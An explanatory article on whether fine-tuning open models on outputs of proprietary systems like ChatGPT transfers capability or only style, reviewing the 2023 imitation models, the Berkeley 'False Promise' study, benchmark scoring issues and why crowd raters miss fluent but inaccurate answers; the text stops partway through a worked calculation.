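# Whether imitating proprietary language models transfers capability or only style

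## What imitating a proprietary model involves

Model imitation means training one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Usually the teacher is a strong commercial system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the student is a smaller model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. In early 2023, several groups reported spending a few hundred dollars to train students that seemed close to OpenAI's models. Researchers have disagreed since then about whether such students gain some of the teacher's knowledge and ability or mainly its way of writing.

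### Base models, fine-tuning and APIs

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights over an enormous body of text so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Meta pretrained LLaMA, a family of models it released in early 2023, on about a trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If someone types in a question, the model may answer it or may produce a page of similar questions, because web pages often list questions in a row.

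Supervised fine-tuning mostly fixes this. Developers continue the same next-token training on example prompts paired with good responses until the model responds as an assistant would. Commercial developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

A company that sells a proprietary model normally keeps it on its own servers and offers access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send a prompt and get text back. Customers can send any prompt, but they cannot see the training data, the architecture or the next-token probabilities, as Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, the Berkeley study that tested the early claims of near parity. An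 imitator therefore has only the text to work with. The terms of service of most commercial APIs also forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

### Choosing prompts, collecting answers, training

The imitator first chooses prompts based on how much of the teacher model's behaviour the student model should copy. Gudibande and colleagues distinguish task-specific imitation, which covers one kind of task, such as answering questions about Wikipedia entities, from broad imitation, which aims to copy the teacher's whole range of behaviour. Broad imitation needs a far more varied set of prompts.

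Few people have tens of thousands of varied prompts, so the early projects had to generate or collect them. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions with human-written answers and used samples of them to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write more. This produced 52,000 instructions, which the same model also answered. For *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues took prompts from public datasets and sent them to GPT-3.5-Turbo. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) used about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, without querying the API.

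The imitator then cleans the data. Anand and colleagues collected roughly a million prompt-response pairs in a week and removed the failed and malformed ones, leaving 806,199. They then dropped an entire source whose prompts produced short, repetitive answers, which left 437,605. Neither filter checked whether answers were correct, so the teacher's mistakes stayed in the data.

Training then works as in any supervised fine-tuning. The developer joins each prompt to its answer, with markers between the user's part and the model's, and minimises this loss:

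```
loss = − Σ log p_student(token | prompt, earlier tokens)
```

The sum includes only the tokens of the teacher's answer and omits the prompt tokens, because the student should learn to answer questions, not write them. Suppose the teacher wrote "17 × 24 = 408". If the student gives "408" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the teacher's tokens a little more probable.

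In the sum, "408" counts as much as any token in the friendly opening or the closing offer of further help, even though it is the token that matters. A student can lower its loss a good deal by getting the phrasing and layout right, because these are common to thousands of answers, while each particular fact or calculation may appear only once.

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. The student gets only examples to copy, with no signal about which of its own behaviours to drop. Also, during training it always predicts the next token after the teacher's words, but in use it has to continue from its own. If it writes 398 where the teacher would have written 408, it has to continue from a mistake the training data never covered, and later steps build on that mistake.

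Some evidence suggests that these weaknesses matter in practice. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained students on 200,000 GPT-5-Chat responses. Plain fine-tuning raised a 14-billion-parameter student's score from 50.0 to 50.6 on held-out prompts from the same source, but lowered it from 49.1 to 48.2 on a different prompt set. It also reproduced more of the teacher's short word sequences than a rival method, yet scored worse. However, the same paper proposed the rival method, and another language model assigned the scores. The student had also already been through post-training, so it had less to gain than a base model would.

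### What the hidden probabilities would add

Distillation is the wider practice of training one model on another's outputs, and it began with a richer signal than text. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), trained a small network to match the probabilities that a large one gave to every possible label. For a language model the equivalent loss is:

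```
loss = − Σ_positions Σ_v p_teacher(v | prompt, earlier tokens)
                       × log p_student(v | prompt, earlier tokens)
```

Here *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. Imitation is the special case in which the developer doesn't know the teacher's probabilities, so they assign probability 1 to the token the teacher produced and 0 to all others. The inner sum then reduces to a single term, which gives the first formula.

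The lost probabilities can be useful. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives the example of an image for which the teacher assigns high probability to several labels. The student learns from this that the image lies near a boundary between classes, which it could not learn from a single label. Likewise, a teacher asked for the capital of Tanzania might assign a probability of 0.9 to "Dodoma" and 0.08 to "Dar es Salaam", but the written answer "Dodoma" shows neither probability.

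Still, the two losses have the same target. If the imitator sampled the teacher's answers repeatedly from its unaltered probabilities, the frequencies would approach those probabilities, and the average text loss would approach the full loss. Hiding the probabilities makes each answer less informative, but the imitator could in principle still learn any of the teacher's behaviours. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, could have used the full probabilities of its own reasoning model R1, but trained its small R1 students by plain fine-tuning on R1's text, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

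An outsider does lose a convenient way to correct the student's own writing. In 2026, many leading developers adopted a method in which the student writes and the teacher scores every token. They often use it to merge several specialist models into one. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, which an API that returns only text doesn't provide.

### The imitators of 2023 and the "90%" claim

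Four projects from March and April 2023 set the terms of the debate. All of them fine-tuned LLaMA.

| Model | Student | Teacher's text | Reported cost | Reported comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | LLaMA 7B | 52,000 responses from text-davinci-003 | Under $600 | 90 wins to 89 against its teacher |
| Vicuna | LLaMA 13B | About 70,000 ChatGPT conversations | About $300 | 92% of ChatGPT's total score, with GPT-4 as judge |
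| Koala | LLaMA 13B | ChatGPT dialogues plus other public data | Under $100 | At least tied with ChatGPT in over half of cases |
| GPT4All | LLaMA 7B | 437,605 responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo | About $1,300, failed runs included | Predicted reference answers better than an Alpaca model; no comparison with ChatGPT |

The judges varied a lot. For Alpaca, they were the five student authors, who compared answers without knowing which model wrote each one. Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *Koala*, used about 100 crowd workers and 180 real user queries. They also warned that small models may pick up the confident style of large ones before becoming as factually accurate, which is roughly the concern the Berkeley study later tested.

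Vicuna's figure was the most widely repeated. The Vicuna team used GPT-4 to help write 80 questions in eight categories, then put Vicuna's answer and another model's answer into a single prompt and had GPT-4 score each out of ten. Over the 80 questions, Vicuna scored a total of 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The headline figure was "90%*", with the asterisk pointing to a note that described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

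That caution was warranted. On the same 80 questions, Vicuna scored 694 when its answers appeared beside those of the LLaMA base model. Changing the opponent therefore moved Vicuna's total by 56 points, slightly more than the 55 that separated it from ChatGPT. The base model scored 513, about 74% of ChatGPT's score, though this comparison is rough because the two scores come from different pairings. Since an untuned base model already reaches about 74%, Vicuna's 92% is much less impressive than it sounds.

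GPT-4 also judged answers to some of the questions poorly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much of the same team, found that with the default prompt GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions. When the prompt included a reference answer, it did so in 3 of 20.

### Four things "it worked" can mean

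A hypothetical example makes the possible outcomes easier to distinguish. A researcher asks a base model how many rolls a bakery has left after filling 17 trays with 24 rolls each and throwing away 39. The answer is 369. The researcher writes 200 versions with different numbers, so that a memorised answer won't help, and the base model gets 5% of them right at the first attempt. A developer then trains the base model on a teacher model's answers.

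The student may copy only the teacher's style. The base model often followed the bakery question with more bakery questions. In that case, the student's response after training restates the problem, numbers its steps and ends with a confident "379". The response looks far better, but first attempts still succeed 5% of the time.

Suppose a base model correctly answers 5% of 200 test questions on the first attempt, and training raises this to 80%. This looks like new ability, but the base model may have had it all along and used it unreliably, in which case training elicited it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same score. Researchers can tell them apart by sampling many answers per question and counting the share of questions with at least one correct answer, a measure called pass@k,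 where *k* is the number of samples. If the base model has a 5% chance on each question, it will solve about 96% of them at least once in 64 attempts. If it always solves ten easy questions and never the other 190, its pass@64 stays at 5%. Researchers can also put a few worked examples in the base model's prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so any improvement comes from ability the model already had.

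When pass@64 itself rises from 5% to 95%, the student has learned something. It has gained a narrow skill if only tray-and-roll arithmetic improves, but broad capability if pass@64 also rises on tasks the teacher's text did not cover, such as probability puzzles and programming. A claim of "near parity with ChatGPT" seems to imply the broader gain.

| Outcome | First attempt, before and after | 64 attempts, before and after | 64 attempts on tasks outside the data |
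|---|---|---|---|
| Copied style | 5%, 5% | No change | No change |
| Elicited ability | 5%, 80% | 96%, 96% | No change |
| Narrow new skill | 5%, 80% | 5%, 95% | No change |
| Broad new capability | 5%, 80% | 5%, 95% | Rises |

A real student model can show several of these outcomes at once. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that nearly all knowledge and capability come from pretraining, mostly predicts the outcomes in the top two rows. When a model is sampled many times, a correct answer can also come from luck. A program guessing uniformly among the whole numbers from 0 to 999 would hit 369 at least once in about 23% of batches of 256, so it helps to read the working as well as the answer.

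*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) ran this kind of comparison on a small maths model and a student made from it with 800,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1. On a 2025 competition exam, pass@256 was 56.7% for the base model and 70.0% for the student. A second student, trained to pick up R1's reasoning patterns without new knowledge, beat the base model with few samples but lost its lead as the number grew, which is the pattern expected from elicitation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) also found that a distilled student beat its base model at every number of samples, but it attributes the gain to new reasoning patterns. The test can therefore show that a student gained something new, but it can't identify what the student gained.

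### The benchmarks

Seven tests recur in the evidence on imitation:

- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school level to professional exams.
- Natural Questions: factual questions that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia.
- HumanEval: 164 short Python programming problems, which a computer marks by running the code.
- GSM8K: grade-school maths word problems with a single number as the answer.
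- IFEval: prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count.
- MT-Bench: 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, which GPT-4 usually marks out of ten.
- AIME: a US competition exam for strong high-school students, with 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

Vicuna-13B closed much more of the gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5 on one test than on another. When Zheng and colleagues rescored it on MT-Bench, it got 6.39, compared with 2.61 for LLaMA and 7.94 for GPT-3.5, which closes about 71% of the gap. On MMLU, it got 52.1, compared with 47.0 for LLaMA and 70.0 for GPT-3.5, which closes about 22%.

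Results for the smaller Vicuna-7B separate style from knowledge more clearly. A version trained on only 3,000 selected conversations scored 5.95 on MT-Bench, and one trained on the full dataset scored 6.00. Their MMLU scores were 37.3 and 47.1, compared with 35.2 for the base model. The model needed little data to learn the style that GPT-4 prefers, while its knowledge score kept rising with more. A single-attempt score doesn't show whether the extra conversations taught the model anything or only drew out what LLaMA already knew.

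## The 2023 Berkeley tests: more imitation data or a better base model

In May 2023, about two months after the Alpaca and Vicuna releases, Gudibande and colleagues tested whether students like these had come close to ChatGPT. Several of the researchers had built one such student, Koala, a few weeks earlier. A developer can try to improve an imitation model by collecting more of the teacher's text or by starting from a stronger base model. The Berkeley team varied both and measured the results on benchmarks with checkable answers.

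"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concludes that using a stronger base model helps far more than adding imitation data. That conclusion has held up well. The paper's other main finding, that broad imitation adds almost nothing to a student model's benchmark scores, is less certain, because other groups trained similar students on similar data and saw clear gains.

### Students, data and training

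The students were GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, and the 7B and 13B versions of LLaMA.

For broad imitation, the team gathered text that ChatGPT users had already posted online. They started with about 90,000 ShareGPT dialogues and kept about 50,000 after removing repeated queries and non-English text. They added about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a public dataset that pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord. The queries were varied. Of 50 ShareGPT queries checked by hand, 31% asked for a piece of writing, 16% were general questions, 16% involved code and 4% asked for a summary.

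For task-specific imitation, the team copied ChatGPT only on questions like those in Natural Questions. They picked ten questions from the benchmark's validation set, such as "how many episodes are in one punch man season 1" (the answer is 12). They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of the ten and asked for similar questions with answers of a few words, until they had 6,000 new examples.

Training used the standard method, with one pass through the data. The datasets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Even the largest was less than a six-thousandth the size of LLaMA's pretraining data.

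The team then tested the students on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt ("five-shot"), on HumanEval with none ("zero-shot"), and on Natural Questions. They also collected ratings from crowdworkers and measured how closely the students' style matched ChatGPT's.

### Results along the two axes

Training the 13B student on more conversations, up to 150 million tokens, barely improved its MMLU and HumanEval scores and lowered its Natural Questions score. Students trained on broad imitation data did no better than their base models on any of the three benchmarks. Crowd ratings were much more favourable, but they also levelled off early as the data grew.

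Changing the base model worked much better than adding imitation data. When the team trained all three models on the same kind of conversations, scores on all three benchmarks rose steadily from GPT-2 to LLaMA 7B to LLaMA 13B. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT gained far more knowledge and skill from the web than LLaMA did, and that an imitation dataset so much smaller than the pretraining data can't make up the difference. They say matching ChatGPT across a broad range of tasks would take an imitation dataset closer in size to a pretraining corpus.

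The tests used only three base models, GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA. GPT-2 differs from LLaMA in training text and design as well as size. Comparing LLaMA 7B with 13B isolates the effect of size better, because Meta trained both on the same number of tokens. On Natural Questions, the 13B model scored 3 points higher than the 7B model without tuning and 5 points higher after training on broad imitation data.

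Pretraining a better base model also costs far more than fine-tuning a student, because it takes a large computing cluster, while the fine-tuning took a few hundred dollars. The finding is therefore discouraging for a group that has to do its own pretraining, but easy to act on for one that can download a bigger model for free.

The paper's explanation for the flat scores is that students improve only on tasks the imitation data covers heavily. This fits the Natural Questions results fairly well, but the coding results are harder to explain, because code made up about a sixth of the sampled ShareGPT queries and HumanEval scores still didn't improve.

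### How much of the Natural Questions gap closed

On Natural Questions, ChatGPT scored 31, the 13B student with task data scored 27, and its base model scored 20. The student therefore closed 7 of the 11 points between the base model and ChatGPT, or 64% of the gap.

| Student | Base model | Broad data | Task data | Gap closed, broad data | Gap closed, task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | −50% | 36% |
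| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | −45% | 64% |

A negative share means the student ended up further from ChatGPT than its base model had been. Training on about 50,000 conversations and 37,000 other exchanges made both students worse, while training on the task data, 6,000 short questions, made both better. The task data also raised the 7B student's score to 22, above the untuned 13B model's 20, so on this one task the right data improved the score more than nearly doubling the model's size did.

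Gudibande and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that an imitator can copy a specific behaviour much more easily than ChatGPT's whole range. The scores support this, but it's less clear that they reflect knowledge at all, because they depend heavily on how a model words its answer.

### Exact match and chatty answers

The team scored Natural Questions by exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. On the *One Punch Man* question, a model gets the point for answering "12" but not for "There are 12 episodes in the first season", although both answers give the same fact.

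This can change scores a lot. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), people judged answers to 301 Natural Questions items. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment when given no examples, and 33.9% and 75.8% with 64 examples in the prompt. The examples raised the exact-match score by 21 points but the human-judged score by only about 4, presumably because they mostly showed the model how short an answer should be.

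ChatGPT's own score of 31 looks far too low for the same reason. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) put the questions to gpt-3.5-turbo in April 2023 for *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* and judged 73.0% of its answers correct. They had first removed questions with outdated or faulty reference answers, which makes their test somewhat easier but can't account for a difference of 42 points.

So the drop from 20 to 15 might mean that the broad student lost knowledge, or that it had learned to answer in full sentences. The Berkeley prompt's instruction to use one or two words at most should have limited this problem, but a student trained on 50,000 long conversations may not have followed it. People could have re-marked the answers to find out which explanation was right, but the team reported only exact match.

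The 64% figure is also doubtful because it is a share of a gap measured in exact-match points, and exact-match scoring gave no credit for a large part of ChatGPT's knowledge. If human judges graded the answers, the remaining gap between the 13B student and ChatGPT could be much larger than 4 points.

MMLU avoids this problem because the team took whichever answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so a chatty style couldn't lower the model's score in the same way. The flat MMLU scores are therefore better evidence against broad imitation than the drop on Natural Questions.

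The Berkeley paper also describes its Natural Questions test inconsistently, as three-shot in the main text and zero-shot in the caption of the results table. The base scores of 17 and 20 look zero-shot, since *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the models, reported 16.8 and 20.1 without examples. If only the fine-tuned students saw examples, the comparison would favour them, and the true benefit of the task data would be smaller than it appears.

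### New facts or a new answer format

The student models could have learned facts from ChatGPT's answers to the 6,000 synthetic questions, or they could have learned only that such questions call for an answer of just a few words. Results for the untuned models, prompted with examples, help distinguish between these possibilities.

| Natural Questions, exact match | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
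| Untuned, no examples | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| Untuned, 1 example | 18.7 | 23.4 |
| Untuned, 5 examples | 22.0 | 28.1 |
| Untuned, 64 examples | 26.1 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 6,000 synthetic questions | 22 | 27 |

Five examples in the prompt raised LLaMA's score about as much as fine-tuning on 6,000. With 64 examples, the untuned 13B model scored slightly above ChatGPT's 31. The untuned models' scores come from Touvron and colleagues, whose prompts may have differed from those in the Berkeley tests, so small differences mean little. Still, it seems the base model could already achieve nearly all of the gain from task data without fine-tuning.

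The 13B student's 7-point gain also seems too large to be explained by new facts. The usual test set has 3,610 questions, so the gain amounts to about 250 extra correct answers. ChatGPT's 6,000 questions would have had to supply about 250 answers that were needed on the test and that LLaMA didn't know. Some overlap is likely, since both sets favour famous people and popular shows, but that much seems implausible.

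To measure how few examples are enough, Ye, Yang and colleagues later fine-tuned four base models on questions about places (*60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, 2024). Most reached or approached their best score with 60 examples, and training on the full dataset gave no significant further gain.

They had also sorted the facts by how well each base model already knew them, sampling ten answers to each of 21 phrasings. After training on 60 examples, LLaMA-2-13B answered 67% to 89% of the questions it had known best beforehand, depending on which examples the team used, but only 0.2% to 7.6% of those whose answers it had never produced in 210 attempts. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, found that models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than models trained on 240, although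 more examples should have helped if students were mainly learning facts.

*Learning or Self-aligning?* (2024) similarly concludes that supervised fine-tuning on instructions mainly helps a model express knowledge it already has. The Berkeley team also describes fine-tuning as a lightweight way to extract knowledge, and warns that training on facts a student lacks may teach it to guess. Their task-specific success therefore probably came from elicitation, with the students learning ChatGPT's style of short answers but drawing mostly on facts already in LLaMA.

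### Confounders and the conference version

Among the weaknesses Gudibande and colleagues list is possible contamination. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what ChatGPT had trained on, so it may have seen some of the test questions. That would inflate its scores and make the gap between it and the imitation models look wider than it was. But it wouldn't explain why more imitation data failed to help, because that result compares each imitation model with its own base model.

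They also used only supervised fine-tuning. An imitator could have the teacher compare or criticise the student's answers and use those judgments for reinforcement learning, which would give the student feedback on its own mistakes. And they used whatever conversations were available rather than choosing prompts that targeted the student's weaknesses. Most imitators were doing the same in early 2023, so the results are a fair test of that practice, but much weaker evidence about what imitation could achieve with better methods.

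The tests were also limited to students of at most 13 billion parameters. A larger model may learn more from the same text, but the Berkeley paper has no evidence either way.

The peer-reviewed version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), softened the wording. The 2023 abstract called imitation "a false promise". The 2024 abstract says that imitation can help train models to follow instructions and avoid toxic outputs, but finds that it falls short in many ways. The later version also says that matching ChatGPT broadly may require an enormous dataset, whereas the earlier one said that it would.

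The new version also added two tests. The broad students again failed to improve on GSM8K, the maths word problems, but they did improve at summarising news articles. The team scored the summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. For the task-specific students, the team collected ChatGPT's summaries of passages from a different dataset, built from Reddit posts.

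| Student | Base model | Broad data | Task data | ChatGPT | Gap closed, broad data | Gap closed, task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 22.1 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 39.9 | 37% | 40% |
| LLaMA 13B | 27.3 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 39.9 | 27% | 50% |

Gudibande and colleagues call the summarisation gains from broad data slight, but for the 7B student they were almost as large as the gains from 200,000 passages of targeted data, even though summaries made up only about 4% of the sampled queries. The paper states that students trained on broad data didn't improve on any benchmark, which its own summarisation results contradict. Word overlap rewards a suitable length and style, so this gain may be elicitation too. Either way, a task's share of the data doesn't predict very well whether it improves. Coding queries were four times as common as summaries, yet coding performance stayed flat.

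### An independent test of twelve datasets

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, June 2023) reported a larger comparison, in which LLaMA 13B was fine-tuned separately on twelve instruction datasets. OpenAI's models had written some of these, and people had written others or adapted them from older language-processing datasets. The ShareGPT set was a public reconstruction of Vicuna's training data, so it contained some of the same kind of data as Berkeley's broad dataset.

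The table gives some of the results. Its HumanEval scores count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works, so they are higher than Berkeley's single-attempt scores.

| Model | Who wrote the answers | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 |
| + ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other chatbots | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 |
| + Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 29.9 |
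| + Code-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 42.5 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| + Flan V2 | People (older datasets) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 |
| + CoT | People (worked reasoning) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 |
| LLaMA 65B, untuned | – | 58.7 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| ChatGPT | – | 67.9 | 76.0 | 88.4 |

Training on ShareGPT conversations raised all three scores, closing about 27% of the gap to ChatGPT on MMLU, 20% on GSM8K and 9% on HumanEval. This contradicts Berkeley's finding that broad imitation left scores on the same benchmarks flat. In response to that finding, Wang and colleagues agreed that existing datasets don't bring a student model close to the best proprietary models, but argued that imitation data can still produce significant gains if it covers a wide enough range of skills.

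Part of the MMLU difference comes from the prompt. Wang's team tested MMLU without examples, and Berkeley used five. LLaMA 13B scores about 47 with five examples, according to Zheng and colleagues, so adding examples to the prompt might have produced most of the rise from 42.3 to 49.3 without any training. But Zheng's team also found gains from training when they tested with five examples, even when they had little more training data than Berkeley's 150 million tokens. Their 7B model went from 35.2 to 44.1 after training on 184 million tokens of ShareGPT text.

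Berkeley's training settings may have limited the students' performance. The team gradually raised the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, over the first 1,000 steps. At 32 blocks of 2,048 tokens per step, that takes about 66 million tokens. If they used the same schedule for every run, the smaller runs ended before reaching the full rate, and the largest spent over 40% of its steps below it. This explanation is only a guess, since the groups also differed in how they cleaned the data and ran the tests.

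The student models in Wang's comparison apparently gained little from their teachers on MMLU. Flan V2, whose answers came from older datasets with no chatbot involved, improved scores more than ShareGPT did. GSM8K is stronger evidence of a real change, because the untuned model scored only 14.5 even with eight worked solutions in the prompt. Even there, reasoning written by people helped more than ShareGPT did, so the student needed worked steps, but not necessarily from ChatGPT.

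The comparison supports Berkeley's claim that narrow data works well for improving a specific skill. Code-Alpaca's 20,000 short examples raised HumanEval scores as much as the whole ShareGPT set did, while MMLU scores stayed about the same and GSM8K scores fell slightly.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* also gives some support to the idea that exact match exaggerated Berkeley's losses on Natural Questions. TyDi QA, a reading comprehension test in 11 languages, is scored by word overlap with a short reference answer, which penalises long answers. Training on ShareGPT lowered LLaMA 13B's score from 43.2 to 30.5. Training on Open Assistant, a set of long answers written by volunteers, lowered it to 33.4, so the loss doesn't depend on imitating a chatbot. Two causes may have contributed. Wang and colleagues blame the style of the data, and they also suspect that the models forgot some of their skill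 in other languages, since most of the datasets contain little besides English.

GPT-4's judgments reflected few of these differences. When it compared the students' answers with text-davinci-003's, the ShareGPT student won 70.5% of comparisons and the Flan V2 student won only 3.2%, although the Flan V2 student had the higher MMLU score. Across the 13B students, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens per answer.

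On the value of a better base model, the two studies agree, and Wang's evidence is the cleaner of the two. The team gave four base models of about 7 billion parameters the same mixture of human and GPT-written data. Their average scores over six tests followed the amount of pretraining:

| Base model | Pretraining tokens | Average after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 180 billion | 22.2 |
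| Pythia 6.9B | 300 billion | 26.2 |
| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 38.3 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 trillion | 45.7 |

Unlike in Berkeley's comparison, model size can't explain these differences, although the quality of the pretraining text also varied. Moving from LLaMA 13B to 65B without fine-tuning also helped, adding 16.4 points on MMLU and 35.5 on GSM8K, while fine-tuning the 13B model on ShareGPT added 7.0 and 12.5. Pretraining the 65B model took roughly seven times as much computation as pretraining the 13B model.

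Fine-tuning also raised MMLU scores less as the base model improved. The same mixture of data added 13.3 points to LLaMA 7B's score, 7.0 to 13B's, 3.1 to 30B's and 0.5 to 65B's. GSM8K scores followed this pattern less closely. The 65B model still gained 9 points, from 50 to 59, which left it 17 points behind ChatGPT.

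## How style is copied and why raters missed the errors

Crowd workers judged about 70% of the Berkeley imitation models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the later benchmark results didn't match these ratings. According to Gudibande and colleagues, the ratings were high because the models had learned to write in ChatGPT's style, and workers without expert knowledge couldn't easily tell that the content was worse.

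### How closely the students matched ChatGPT

To measure style, the team compared answers from untuned LLaMA and three imitation models with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough ceiling for how well any imitator could do.

| Measure | LLaMA, untuned | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
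|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

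With 150 million tokens of imitation data, the student came within two points of the ceiling on lists and reached it on tone. Most of the change came in the first 20 million tokens, which were enough for the authoritative tone and took the length correlation about four-fifths of the way to its ceiling. Word overlap ended furthest from its ceiling in relative terms, perhaps because word choice depends partly on what an answer claims.

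The list measure can overstate imitation a little, because a student that put a list in every answer would score 100%. A student could not raise the length correlation just by always writing long answers, so the rise from −0.11 to 0.62 suggests that the students learned which prompts ChatGPT answers at length.

The students' output also became less toxic as they trained on more imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that can lead a model into offensive text, and scored the results with an automatic toxicity classifier. They say the students had learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. OpenAI had put a lot of work into that behaviour, and the imitators got it without labelling any harmful requests.

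### The rating experiment

The team recruited 71 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to compare answers to 255 prompts that were not in the training data. For each prompt, a worker saw one answer from ChatGPT and one from a student, unlabelled and in random order, and chose the better one or called them equal. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The workers earned roughly $15 an hour, and the ratings cost about $5,000.

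Majority voting guards against careless clicks, but it doesn't help when all three workers miss the same error. The team also removed coding prompts because crowd workers can't review code reliably. That was sensible, but it excluded requests where a wrong answer is easy to expose by running the code.

The 70% figure also sounds better than it is, because it includes ties. ChatGPT won the other 30% or so outright. If a tie counts as half a win, the students' win rate could be anywhere from 35% (no outright wins) to 70% (no ties).

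GPT-4 judged responses to the same prompts and gave similar results, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. Its ratings levelled off with more imitation data, as the workers' had, and both sets of ratings rose as the base model got bigger. The raters therefore noticed some real differences in quality, but their ratings misled people by placing the students so close to ChatGPT.

### A fluent answer with the facts wrong

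One of the paper's examples is an answer to the question "How does actor critic improve over REINFORCE?" Both are reinforcement learning methods. REINFORCE lets a program act for a while, adds up the reward, and makes the actions it took more likely if the total was high. The total depends a lot on luck, so the program learns from a noisy signal. Actor-critic methods add a second learned function, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect from each situation. The actor, which chooses the actions, then learns from whether the reward was higher or lower than the critic's estimate, which reduces the noise.

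ChatGPT's answer opens with an overview, lists three changes and closes with a summary. It mentions the critic and the reduced noise, and it is mostly correct.

The student's answer has the same layout, but all four differences it lists are wrong. The first is that actor-critic uses a single critic while REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, but standard REINFORCE has no critic. Another is that REINFORCE learns the "policy" and the "actor" separately, although these are two names for the same thing, as the answer's opening sentence indicates. Gudibande and colleagues call the answer completely inaccurate, which is slightly harsh on the opening sentence but fair to the rest.

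A reader who knows that REINFORCE has no critic will see the problem at once, but other readers will see only a tidy, confident comparison that uses the right technical terms.

### How a large gap in accuracy can disappear

A toy calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a teacher answers 80% of questions correctly and a student 50%, their mistakes are independent, and their answers look equally good. A rater who can always check the answers will judge them like this:

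| Outcome | Share of questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the teacher is right | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | Teacher |
| Only the student is right | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | Student |
| Both are right | 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% | Tie |
| Both are wrong | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% | Tie |

If ties count as half, this rater prefers the teacher 40 + 25 = 65% of the time. So even with perfect checking, a 30-point accuracy gap moves the result only 15 points from an even split. The same rater would call the student "equal or better" on 60% of questions, not far below the Berkeley figure of 70%.

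Now suppose the rater can check only a fifth of the questions and has no preference on the rest. The teacher's share falls to 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 50% = 53%. In general:

```
preference for teacher = 0.5 + c × (a − b) / 2
```

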